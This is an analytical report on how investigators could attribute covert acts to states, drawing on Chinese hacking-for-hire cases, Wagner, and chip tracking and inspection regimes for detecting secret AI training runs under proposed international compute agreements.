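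If the charges are accurate, intelligence officers managed the people who carried out the break-ins, which is good evidence of state direction. But no court has tested the indictment at trial, and the defendants are in China, which does not extradite its citizens. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the United States had made up the accusations, demanded that it drop the charges, and accused the CIA of hacking Chinese targets.

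The most detailed evidence came from files leaked from i-SOON, a company with offices in Shanghai and Chengdu. In February 2024 an unknown person posted hundreds of its internal files online, including contracts, product manuals and years of staff messages. Two employees told reporters that the leak was real and that Chinese police were investigating it. The files showed that i-SOON sold hacking tools and stolen data to the police, state security and the military. They also showed ordinary business problems, with employees complaining about low pay and managers worrying about losing customers.

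In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight i-SOON employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. They alleged that i-SOON had worked with at least 43 police and state security bureaus and billed roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called for conclusions based on evidence instead of "groundless speculation". That answer was not very convincing after the i-SOON leak, although China has never confirmed that the leaked files are genuine.

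According to the prosecutors, i-SOON sometimes broke into a network at a government bureau's request, and at other times chose the target itself, stole the data and then looked for a buyer. The same employees might do both in the same month, with the same tools and for the same customer. Proving that i-SOON worked for the Chinese state therefore does not prove that the state ordered any particular break-in. To show that, investigators would have to look for a request made before the break-in.

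The Chinese government is not known to have prosecuted anyone at the three companies for breaking into foreign networks. This suggests that it tolerated their work, but does not show that it ordered the break-ins.

### Wagner

Wagner was a Russian mercenary force that fought in Ukraine, Syria, Libya and several other African countries from 2014. Russian law prohibits mercenary work, and for years officials treated Wagner as unconnected to the government. In January 2020 President Vladimir Putin said that any Russians fighting in Libya did not represent the Russian state or receive money from it. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who ran Wagner, denied any connection with it and sued journalists who reported one. He did not admit that he had founded it until September 2022.

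There was already plenty of evidence against these denials. Wagner trained in southern Russia next to a base of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Its fighters traveled on military aircraft and received state medals, and its commander, Dmitry Utkin, was photographed with Putin at a Kremlin reception in 2016. Most experts concluded that Wagner depended on the Russian armed forces, but it was harder to tell whether the government had ordered any particular operation.

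In February 2018 several hundred fighters, many of them from Wagner, attacked a position in eastern Syria where American troops were stationed. Russian officers told the Americans over a military hotline that the attackers were not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the attackers. The Washington Post later reported that US intelligence had intercepted Prigozhin telling a Syrian official that an unnamed Russian minister had given him permission for a "fast and strong" move.

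An intercept like this can connect a government to one attack, but Prigozhin may have been boasting to impress a client. Even if he was telling the truth, a minister who permits an attack has not necessarily ordered it. The public has also seen only a newspaper's description of the conversation.

In June 2023, Wagner mutinied and sent a column toward Moscow. Three days after the mutiny ended, Putin told soldiers that the state had fully funded Wagner, paying it about 86 billion rubles, or roughly $1 billion, between May 2022 and May 2023. His statement was a reversal, and probably a self-interested one, since he wanted to portray Wagner's leaders as ungrateful. Two weeks later, he told the newspaper Kommersant that Wagner did not exist, because Russian law had no provision for private military companies.

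Putin's admission is strong evidence that Russia funded Wagner, because he had previously denied paying for its operations and gained little abroad by changing his story. But his figures covered a single year, mostly of fighting in Ukraine, so they do not show who paid for or ordered the 2018 attack in Syria. Even full funding would not make every Wagner operation an act of Russia under the International Court of Justice's effective control test, and the mutiny showed that Wagner could defy the government while depending on its money.

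### Which evidence shows direction?

The table ranks the evidence from these cases by how well it could show that a state directed a specific act, assuming the evidence is genuine. The order is a judgment and depends on the details of each case.

| Rank | Kind of evidence | Example | What it shows about a specific act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An official's request or order for the act | Bureaus that allegedly asked i-SOON for particular break-ins | Direction, if the request came first and the official had authority |
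| 2 | Officials managing the people who did it | Intelligence officers at Hainan Xiandun, according to US prosecutors | Probable direction, though staff may have acted on their own |
| 3 | Payment for a particular result | i-SOON's prices for each email inbox | Direction if both sides agreed on the job in advance; otherwise only a purchase |
| 4 | General funding of the organization | Putin's figures for Wagner | The state made the work possible and had influence over it |
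| 5 | Partnerships, shared premises or other contracts | Boyusec's government partner | Contact with the state and an opportunity to receive instructions |
| 6 | Shares, subsidies, awards or regulation | The cases against Xiaomi, DJI and Alibaba | Almost nothing |

The ranking excludes technical evidence and company records because they mainly help establish who carried out an act, as in the Boyusec case.

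The rank of an official admission also depends on what the official admits. Putin's admission that Russia had paid Wagner belongs in the fourth row. If he had said that a minister approved the attack in Syria, his statement would have been much closer to the first row.

Timing can matter as much as the kind of evidence. A bureau that bought stolen data from i-SOON might have commissioned the theft or only taken advantage of it. A message or deposit dated before the break-in would help show which happened, while a later invoice might not. Investigators should therefore try to establish when officials first became involved, as well as whether they benefited.

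The highest-ranked evidence is often hard to verify. People can forge chat messages, and an intelligence agency may refuse to explain how it intercepted a call. A shareholding is usually easier to check, although the Pentagon has misread one. The i-SOON leak was more convincing than a single document would have been because it contained many mundane records that fit together, and employees confirmed that it was real. But the leaker remains anonymous, and outsiders cannot know what that person left out.

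Weaker pieces of evidence can support each other only if they are independent. The Pentagon based all six of its findings about WuXi's research on the same misreading of one document, so they amounted to a single piece of evidence. A payment record, a former employee's testimony and an intercepted message would together be much stronger evidence, because a mistake in one would not affect the others. Even a long and accurate list of subsidies, awards and investors may not show who ordered a particular act.

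## Could investigators tell who was behind a covert AI training run?

Investigators would have a reasonable chance of finding a large covert training run and the company that carried it out, but showing that a government had ordered it would be much harder. Most of the checks researchers have proposed measure chips, electricity and computing, which look the same whoever gave the order.

Research on verification has mostly not addressed how to identify who is behind a covert training run. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Its examples include the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the size of computing resources. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect governments to be involved in the major AI projects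 of the future, and they plan for a well-resourced state that tries to cheat. Assuming that a state is behind the violation is sensible when designing checks that are hard to beat, but an accuser would have to prove it.

### How small a banned run can be

A run that breaks a compute cap need not be large by commercial standards. Suppose that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its top 16-bit speed, and draws 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training, would take 1,000 chips about a month:

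*10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days*

The chips would draw 1.3 megawatts. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 chips the same 29 days, and they would draw 13 megawatts. These assumptions are cautious, because at the 8-bit speed used in the earlier calculations, a developer would need fewer than half as many chips.

Large commercial data centers draw tens of megawatts, and the biggest AI sites draw hundreds, so a 1.3-megawatt run could be the work of one of many tenants in a building. At the draft treaty's 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, and renting them for a month would cost a company far less.

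Companies already rent clusters of this size. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that INF Tech rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from an Indonesian firm, apparently without breaking the law. INF Tech is a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. A Blackwell chip is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so on the same assumptions this cluster could complete a 10^24 run in about five days. The cluster's size would not suggest that a government was involved.

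The Decoder, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that companies planned to use more than 115,000 H100 or H200 chips in 39 data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, China. That is an average of nearly 3,000 chips per site, enough for a 10^24 FLOP training run in about ten days. One of the companies, the energy firm Nyocor, planned to start with 250 H100 servers. At the usual eight chips per server, those could complete the same run in about two weeks.

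### Chip tracking and supplier records

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips rather than relying on finding secret data centers. They argue that hidden sites may be difficult to detect, that developers are getting better at spreading one run over several sites, and that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure none were removed. A verifier might also be able to estimate where future chips are from how quickly they respond to servers in known places.

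The supply chain for AI chips is narrow. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replying to the objection that countries would cheat, notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines used to make them. Inspectors in a few factories could therefore count most new chips as they are made, although China is building its own supply chain.

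Missing chips would be like the missing growth media in Iraq. They would show that the official account was incomplete and that someone might have the means to break the cap, but not that anyone had trained a model. Supplier records could identify the first buyer and perhaps later ones.

These records sometimes reveal a buyer's ties to the state. C4ADS (2026), an American research nonprofit, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that traders diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

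This is good evidence of where the chips went, but weak evidence of what the Chinese government wanted done with them. A public university with defense ties may also buy chips for ordinary research. Even if all the buyers pooled their chips, 56 chips as fast as an H100 would need about 17 months to reach 10^24 FLOP. By contrast, the project documents in the Bloomberg investigation showed which companies wanted the chips and where, but not how the companies intended to get them.

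An American claim about the Chinese developer DeepSeek is closer to the case of a covert run. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) relayed another outlet's report that the US government believed DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on Blackwell chips, probably in violation of export controls. The government also believed that DeepSeek had a data center full of these chips in Inner Mongolia, but was unsure exactly how it had obtained them. If the claim is right, officials were able to identify who trained the model without knowing exactly how the company got the chips. Even a complete purchase history would not necessarily show whether a Chinese official had approved the purchase.

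Supplier records would be much stronger evidence of state direction if a ministry had bought the chips and assigned them to a company for a particular run. Otherwise, an investigator would have to consider that Chinese firms have their own commercial reasons to evade American export controls and that their government has little reason to stop them.

### Power, satellites and site visits

Satellite images and electricity records are more useful for finding large sites than for determining what happens inside them. Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence services could probably locate the 13-megawatt site in the example, but that the 1.3-megawatt site is a borderline case. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably distinguish training from other work by measuring power use, at least against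 a determined state.

Investigators could learn little from either source of evidence about who gave the orders. Officials might have arranged a fast grid connection or cheap power, but governments do this for many data centers they want to attract. A site inside a military base would be stronger evidence, because the armed forces control who can use it. Even then, investigators would need to find out who owned the chips and what the tenant had agreed to do.

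Inspectors who got inside could count the chips, examine the network and ask for the tenants' names. They might also find contracts, visitor logs or staff who worked for a ministry, which would be more useful for attribution than the machines. But inspectors with a mandate only to count chips might have no right to see this evidence. Managed access, which lets inspectors check a site while its unrelated secrets stay hidden, could exclude the same papers, because a customer list is a legitimate business secret even if it names the sponsor.

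### Checks of declared computing

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two broad tasks. One is to check that declared computing follows the rules. The other is to make sure that nobody is doing undeclared large-scale computing, either in known data centers or on hidden chips.

One proposed method for known data centers is compute accounting. The operator records what its chips did, and a verifier reruns a sample of the recorded jobs on trusted machines. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a banned run. At the speed assumed above, a banned run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 694,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the verifier would have to account for more than 90 percent of them to rule out a banned run that month. At a site ten times larger, the figure would be above 99 percent.

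Security features in a chip could also log its activity, a device on the network could compare the traffic between chips with the declared job, and separate sensors could measure power use. Baker and colleagues think that each method could eventually provide strong evidence on its own, but that states could probably evade all of them until researchers solve some difficult technical problems. Their study also concentrates on thousands of chips running for several months, which is a larger operation than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips for 29 days.

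If these checks worked, they would provide the best technical evidence of a violation. They could show the size of the run, when it started and which account had reserved the chips. The account, which might belong to a company, a university or a government office, would help identify who carried out the run. But the logs would look much the same whether a ministry had ordered the run or an executive had approved it on their own initiative.

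A false declaration might reveal more. If a government had inspected the data center itself and certified the company's records, investigators could ask how its inspectors missed a month of work by 1,000 chips. The inspectors might have been complicit, incompetent, or deceived by the company. The people who prepared and signed the declaration would be important witnesses.

### Staff and intelligence

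People are the most promising source of evidence about who directed a training run, because they can describe conversations that no sensor records. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification. Unlike the technical layers, these do not require new inventions. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims.

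A technician might notice an undeclared job, and a researcher might recognize a model too capable to have come from a legal run. But like the defectors from Biopreparat, they might know little about the decisions behind the work. Only someone who dealt with the government or handled the money would be likely to know about an official order.

In one article, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to frontier research. The researcher also guesses that without the top 500, progress in frontier algorithms might fall to a third of its present rate. If so, other governments could check what a fairly small group of people was doing. They would look for researchers who had left their usual work without a good explanation, which might point to a secret project and give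 investigators a list of people to interview.

Another proposal would place foreign auditors inside AI companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at every US nuclear power plant. An auditor who spent months in a company could learn who attended meetings and which projects received unusual protection, which would be much more useful for attribution than a one-day count of chips. But the auditor would see only the company's side of its relationship with the state, and officials could meet the chief executive elsewhere.

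Intelligence agencies are the most likely to get evidence from inside a government. They can intercept messages, recruit officials and follow payments without that government's consent. Baker and colleagues point out that third parties have difficulty verifying what the agencies find, so an agency might be confident that a minister ordered a training run but be unable to convince a neutral government.

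These methods also work better on larger projects, which need more people, chips and electricity and so provide more chances for a leak. The smallest banned runs would be the hardest to investigate and also the easiest for a company to carry out alone.

### How many chips might nobody find?

Nobody has tested the kind of chip-tracking system a compute cap would need, so estimates of what it would miss are mostly informed guesses. The table compares the main estimates with an estimate of actual smuggling. The figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, come from its *Plan A* scenario, which the next part of this section explains.

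| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher | 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents | Chips that would escape monitoring under MIRI's proposed agreement |
| AI Futures Project | 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a median of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents | What China could divert in the year before an agreement without giving the United States unambiguous evidence |
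| Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000 | Chips smuggled into China through 2025, despite US export controls |

The researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that nobody knows the true number and calls the range a guess. The researcher expects the number to fall as unmonitored chips wear out and thinks it is probably low enough not to be a major concern. That judgment is about whether a hidden project could build AI far more capable than humans, and it would be too optimistic if applied to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Even 10,000 H100s, if someone could use them together, would reach that cap in about three days and could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year.

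Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, based its estimate on indictments and investigative reports, which contained evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled or missing H100-equivalents. Since much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI put the likely total at more than twice that, or roughly a third of China's computing capacity. This suggests that sales records miss many chips when the destination country has not agreed to help. An agreement with inspectors in both countries should track chips better. Still, the estimate is a reason to be skeptical of very high tracking rates that no government has yet achieved.

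### The covert project in Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement introduced *Plan A*, a detailed scenario of what its authors think governments should do about AI. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. *Plan A* assumes that either government might cheat and includes a branch in which China runs a covert project.

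Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two governments would track chips. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to licensed data centers that each side's auditors could visit. They would find most chips in giant data centers that are difficult to hide, and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The contributor reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The equipment to monitor what the chips were doing would take another year or two to prepare.

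In an interview summarized in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says that about 99 percent of AI computing capacity sits in large data centers that their owners could declare. This helps explain why the tracking estimate is so high, but a large site is useful to a verifier only if its owner declares it or someone else finds it.

The 98.5 percent figure is the best known, but it is closer to a bad case than to the project's central estimate. The project's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader, gives an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's capacity. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, gives the median as roughly 0.5 percent. If 0.5 percent is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the world total must be about 300 million, so the estimate is for a future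 with many more chips than today.

A share of the world's chips is also easy to confuse with a share of one country's. Astral Codex Ten says the United States could be confident of observing at least 98.5 percent of *China's* chips. But if China had a fifth of the world's capacity and hid 1.4 percent of the world total, it would be hiding 7 percent of its own.

The estimates assume competent US enforcement and a competent Chinese effort to evade it. They also exclude the chance that someone finds the project later. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up, which lists topics for further research, says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. *Five counterintuitive insights* nevertheless puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or is on course to, at around 20 percent. It thinks the agreement is more likely to break down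 or seriously weaken, and cites a colleague's estimate of about 50 percent over the first ten years.

Critics have questioned whether a covert program of this size would be as slow as the scenario suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculated that a hidden Chinese program would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, mainly because research needs computing power. The project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about six times slower. One reader replied that 1.5 million H100-equivalents is an enormous amount if a human brain needs only about one thousand trillion operations a second, roughly the speed of a single H100. That comparison is speculative, since nobody knows how to turn this much computing into a human-level mind, but it shows how much the estimate depends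 on future algorithms.

Another commenter on the announcement thought researchers might discover methods efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous. The scenario includes measures to slow such discoveries, but in its preferred version companies would publish their training code so that regulators and outside experts could examine it. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates that about 38 percent of total progress would then leak to covert projects in a usable form, compared with 7 percent under the tightest secrecy.

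There are good reasons to publish training methods, but doing so could also make attribution harder. Today, an unusual technique in a secret model might point to the company that invented it. If every developer could read every other developer's code, the same technique would be weak evidence of who trained the model.

One commenter argued that the American and Chinese governments could probably give covert projects more computing power and knowledge than outsiders could. This is more relevant to attributing hidden runs than the objection from the critic Tom Davidson, which is mostly about an open return to competition. He worries that the scenario leaves the world with a great deal of extra computing power, which governments could quickly redirect if the agreement collapsed.

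If that is right, the size of a hidden project would be evidence of state involvement. At the 2025 price, 1.5 million H100s would cost about $47 billion and draw nearly two gigawatts, although newer chips would provide the same capacity with less power. A company probably could not hide a project that large from its own government. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would not be evidence of state involvement. Investigators would also have to show that the chips belonged to one project. Epoch AI estimates that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled, but a national total can consist of many small purchases for unrelated buyers.

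### What a defense contract would prove

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why common ties to the state are poor evidence. Suppose investigators know which company broke a cap and initially think it equally likely that the company acted on government orders or independently. They then learn that it has a defense contract.

How much this should change their minds depends on how common such contracts are in each group. The rule, called Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

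*new odds = old odds × (share of state-directed firms with the evidence ÷ share of independent firms with it)*

Suppose that 90 percent of state-directed firms have a defense contract. If only 10 percent of independent firms have one, finding a contract multiplies the odds that a firm is state-directed by nine, which raises a 50 percent probability to 90 percent. If 60 percent of independent firms have one, finding a contract multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises a 50 percent probability to 60 percent.

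| Independent firms with a defense contract | Probability of direction if this firm has one | Probability if it has none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 10 percent |
| 60 percent | 60 percent | 20 percent |

In the second row, finding no contract lowers the probability by 30 points, while finding one raises it by only 10. This assumes that investigators can see every contract. If they could find only half of the contracts in each group, failing to find one would lower the probability only to 44 percent.

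The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. If investigators had begun with a 20 percent probability of state direction, the same contract would have raised it to 69 percent where few independent firms had one and to 27 percent where most did. Nobody has good data for choosing the starting figure, and historical cases cannot provide it because covers that never failed are missing from the record. An investigator who already distrusts the accused government could therefore reach a confident conclusion from the same contract that leaves a neutral observer unsure.

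The calculation also shows why overlapping ties, like the Pentagon's findings about WuXi, should not count separately. Suppose a contract, a subsidy and a state investor each multiply the odds by 1.5. If they were independent, together they would raise a 50 percent probability to 77 percent. But a large AI company may have all three simply because it is large and works on AI. The second and third ties would then add little information, and multiplying all three would overstate the probability.

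### Evidence that would still discriminate

The most useful evidence is something investigators would often find if a government had ordered the run and almost never find otherwise. It does not have to turn up in most state-directed cases. Continuing the invented example, suppose investigators find an official's written request for the run in 30 percent of state-directed cases, and mistakenly accept a forged or irrelevant document in 1 percent of independent ones. Finding such a request would raise the probability of state direction from 50 to 97 percent. Finding nothing would lower it only to 41 percent, because most state-directed cases would not produce a document either.

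For a training run, some other kinds of evidence could also separate the two explanations:

- **Resources for this run.** A ministry might have paid for the run in advance, or lent the company chips from a government stockpile.
- **Training data.** If a company had trained the hidden model on classified radar recordings or intercepted messages, someone in the government had probably supplied them. Investigators would still need to rule out theft, or a legal project for which the company had received the data earlier.
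- **The first user.** A company acting alone would probably want to put the model into its own products or use it for its own research. If the model went straight to an intelligence agency and nowhere else, state direction would be more likely. A sale months later would be weaker evidence.
- **The official response.** A government that had been deceived would have a reason to seize the company's records and share them. One that blocked its own police, or promoted the executive responsible, would look much more suspicious. But innocent governments also protect their secrets, and a guilty one could prosecute a convenient manager.

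Investigators should state how likely they think it is that a state directed the company, and how much that estimate depends on their assumptions. A government might increase surveillance of a company if it thought state direction was 60 percent likely, but it would need a stronger case to accuse another state of deliberately breaking an agreement.

### How AI differs from pathogens and centrifuges

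AI chips are easier to count than microbes. A laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a small sample, but advanced chips come from a few factories, and each is expensive enough for its seller to keep a record. Chips are more like centrifuges, which also need specialized parts, but the commercial market for chips is far larger. Inspectors would expect to find a thousand AI chips in a data center, whereas uranium-enrichment centrifuges in a watch company's workshop would immediately make them suspicious.

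Nuclear inspectors' main advantage is physical traces, such as the uranium particles at Kalaye Electric. Training a model leaves no comparable residue on a chip, which goes back to ordinary work afterward. The evidence is in job logs, bills and saved copies of the model, which last only as long as someone keeps them. If investigators obtain the model, they may be able to learn something about its training data and methods. But a model is easy to copy, so finding it on a ministry's computers would not prove that the ministry had ordered its training.

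Investigators would also have less time than in earlier cases. In Iran, about six months passed between the public naming of Kalaye Electric and the inspectors' first environmental samples there. A company could complete six 29-day training runs in a row in that time. Biopreparat's institutes operated for years, and their large buildings and staffs gave Western governments repeated chances to learn about them. An AI developer might rent a cluster for only a month before another customer takes it over. Records from before and during the run would therefore be especially valuable, because by the time inspectors visited, the building might be used for something else.

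For attribution, the most important difference between covert weapons work and covert AI training is motive. A private company has very little reason to enrich uranium secretly or develop a new strain of anthrax for missiles. When investigators found such work at an ordinary-looking business, a government was usually the obvious suspect, although Aum Shinrikyo showed that private groups sometimes pursue weapons too. AI companies already want more capable models because they can sell them, use them to speed up their own research and stay ahead of competitors. A company might break a compute cap for the same reasons it trained large models before the cap, so a violation is much weaker evidence that a government was behind it.

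## Can an agreement hold states to account without proof of direction?

An agreement can hold a government to account for a company's secret training run without proof that the government ordered it. The agreement has to require governments to do things that outsiders can check, such as declaring a data center or opening it to inspectors within a day. A government that fails to do these things has broken the agreement, whoever was behind the run. The drawbacks are that an honest government may have to answer for a company that deceived it, and that companies have to let foreign inspectors in.

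Most research on verifying AI agreements does not address this problem. Scher and Thiergart exclude enforcement from their scope. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcing agreements through control of AI chips, covers technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. MIRI's draft treaty covers in much more detail what governments would owe each other for their companies' behavior.

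### What the MIRI draft requires and allows

Scher and colleagues would give each government several duties toward private developers and data center owners:

- Report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, and give the agreement's technical body supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
- Report and halt any run above the limits that the government discovers.
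- Within 120 days, find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into declared facilities. The government must update its register of clusters at least every 90 days.
- Set up an agency that can penalize researchers for prohibited work.
- Protect whistleblowers and treat any contract that would silence them as void. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement.

Companies could keep their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data center and use it remotely.

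The draft does not settle what happens when a company deceives a government that was trying to comply. Under Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents" prohibited development, which could mean that any violation puts the state in breach. Under Article IV, a party must not "permit" a violation, and a government that did not know about one may not have permitted it. Negotiators would need to choose between these readings, because an accused government will prefer the second.

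The enforcement clauses depend much less on who ordered the run. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Separately, any party with credible evidence of a violation may take "Protective Actions" against "a State or other actor". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The draft also makes intent easier to prove by presuming that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. This presumption would apply to a company that secretly trained an oversized translation model.

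This arrangement has two serious weaknesses. The first is that the Council would initially consist only of the United States and China and could act only by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. Enforcement between the two countries that matter most would then depend on what each was willing to do alone. The second is that a party could bomb a data center in a country whose government had done nothing wrong. The drafters justify such strikes as self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would not accept that a training run is one.

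Baker and colleagues suggest more gradual steps, starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations, then moving to temporary pauses of computing clusters or partial penalties. These steps are easier to use when the accuser is only fairly sure of its facts.

### Making the host state answer for every run

The simplest design would hold a state responsible for all large-scale training on its territory, regardless of who owned the chips. An accuser would only have to show that a training run took place and where.

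The 1972 Liability Convention adds a rule of this kind to the Outer Space Treaty's broader provision on private activities. A state is liable for damage on the ground caused by an object launched from its territory, whoever launched it, and the victim does not have to prove fault. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability. The satellite belonged to the government, so the case is weak evidence of how a state would respond to a claim over a private company's accident.

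Location is easier to establish than control, but a rule based only on location can hold the wrong government responsible. When the Shanghai startup INF Tech rented chips in Indonesia, such a rule would have made Indonesia, and not China, responsible for anything the company trained there. The Liability Convention makes every state that takes part in a joint launch liable, and an AI agreement could similarly hold both the host and the developer's home state responsible. Scher and colleagues considered a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Their rules on banned research would make each state responsible for the part within its own jurisdiction.

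Critics could fairly object that this design punishes governments for private acts they did not control, such as Aum Shinrikyo's in Japan. Also, if a government faces the same penalty whether or not it reports a violation, an honest official who discovers a secret run has a reason to hide it.

An agreement could meet much of this objection by separating the breach from the penalty. A first finding might only require the state to stop the run, destroy the model and accept extra monitoring, with lighter terms if it had reported the run itself. Harsher penalties would require evidence that officials knew about the run or had obstructed the investigation. This is fairer, but the question of what officials knew returns whenever the accuser wants more than a remedy. The rule is also easier to defend for large runs, because a competent government should notice 10,000 chips working on one job but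 could easily miss a tenant with 1,000.

### Making an undeclared cluster a breach

A declaration rule applies before anyone has trained anything. Under the MIRI draft, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would be more than 60 times the declaration threshold. A state that had not declared it by the deadline would be in breach even if the chips were idle, and investigators would not have to reconstruct what the chips had computed.

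The register is updated only every 90 days, so it could miss a company that assembled 1,000 chips, finished a 29-day run and dispersed them between updates. But secretly moving the chips into the building would break a separate rule in the draft, which requires 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer of AI chips.

Nuclear inspections provide a good precedent. In September 2005 the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance because of its many failures to report nuclear material and activities, without having to decide whether Iran's leaders had ordered a bomb. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) suggests adapting the itemized inventory that the agency requires of each nuclear facility. Developers or data center operators would confidentially list their chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility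 as low because no international body has the power to demand these lists, but an agreement of the kind discussed here would presumably create such a body.

Reporting duties might also help with attribution. Baker and colleagues point out that a cloud provider or host government should usually notice a violation on its own computers or territory before an international inspector does. If the government reports the company, that suggests the company is to blame, while silence suggests the government is complicit. Inferring complicity from silence is reasonable for a huge site but weak for a small one, which the government may not have noticed.

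Governments would probably object most to what the register revealed. Intelligence agencies and armed forces have clusters above the limit, some for work unrelated to AI training. The register could also serve as a list of targets. The drafters say that consolidating chips makes them easier to disable, and their treaty allows attacks in some circumstances. A government might therefore hide a lawful military cluster. Its failure to declare the cluster would be a breach, but poor evidence of a banned run.

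The draft partly answers this by giving foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites. Rival intelligence services already know where most very large data centers are, so declaring them reveals little. This argument is less convincing for a small military cluster whose existence is secret. Declaring a data center also does not address banned runs inside it, which inspectors could find only by checking how the chips were used.

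### Inspecting private sites on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, already lets international inspectors into private companies. Plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts must declare this to their governments, which pass the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors visit some of these plants each year, about 240 in the years before the Covid-19 pandemic. The visits are routine, so receiving one does not mean a company is under suspicion.

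Any member state of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at an undeclared private site, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Under managed access, that state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. If it blocks access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in another way.

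Scher and colleagues took the chemical convention as their model for challenge inspections, but they changed some important rules.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a request | Three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, within 12 hours | Any member of the Executive Council, initially the United States or China |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | 24 hours after the Council calls for the inspection |
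| Who chooses the inspectors | The head of the OPCW, from a list agreed in advance | The accusing and inspected states must both approve them |
| Annual limit | None | 20 in each party's territory |

The shorter deadline makes sense because computer logs can be erased much faster than a chemical plant can be cleaned. The voting rule is weaker than the chemical convention's, which lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects. The draft requires the consent of everyone on the Council, including the suspect if it is a member. The annual limit is also tight and would cover only about half of the 39 data centers that companies planned in Xinjiang and Qinghai.

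No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, likely for several reasons. The accuser might have to reveal how it learned about the site. If inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the evidence was gone, the suspect would look innocent and the accuser foolish. The suspect could also respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser.

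Governments have also had less dramatic options, such as raising a concern privately. After the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, Britain asked the OPCW to identify the chemical instead of demanding to inspect a Russian site. The longer governments go without using their power to demand an inspection, the more hostile the first request will seem.

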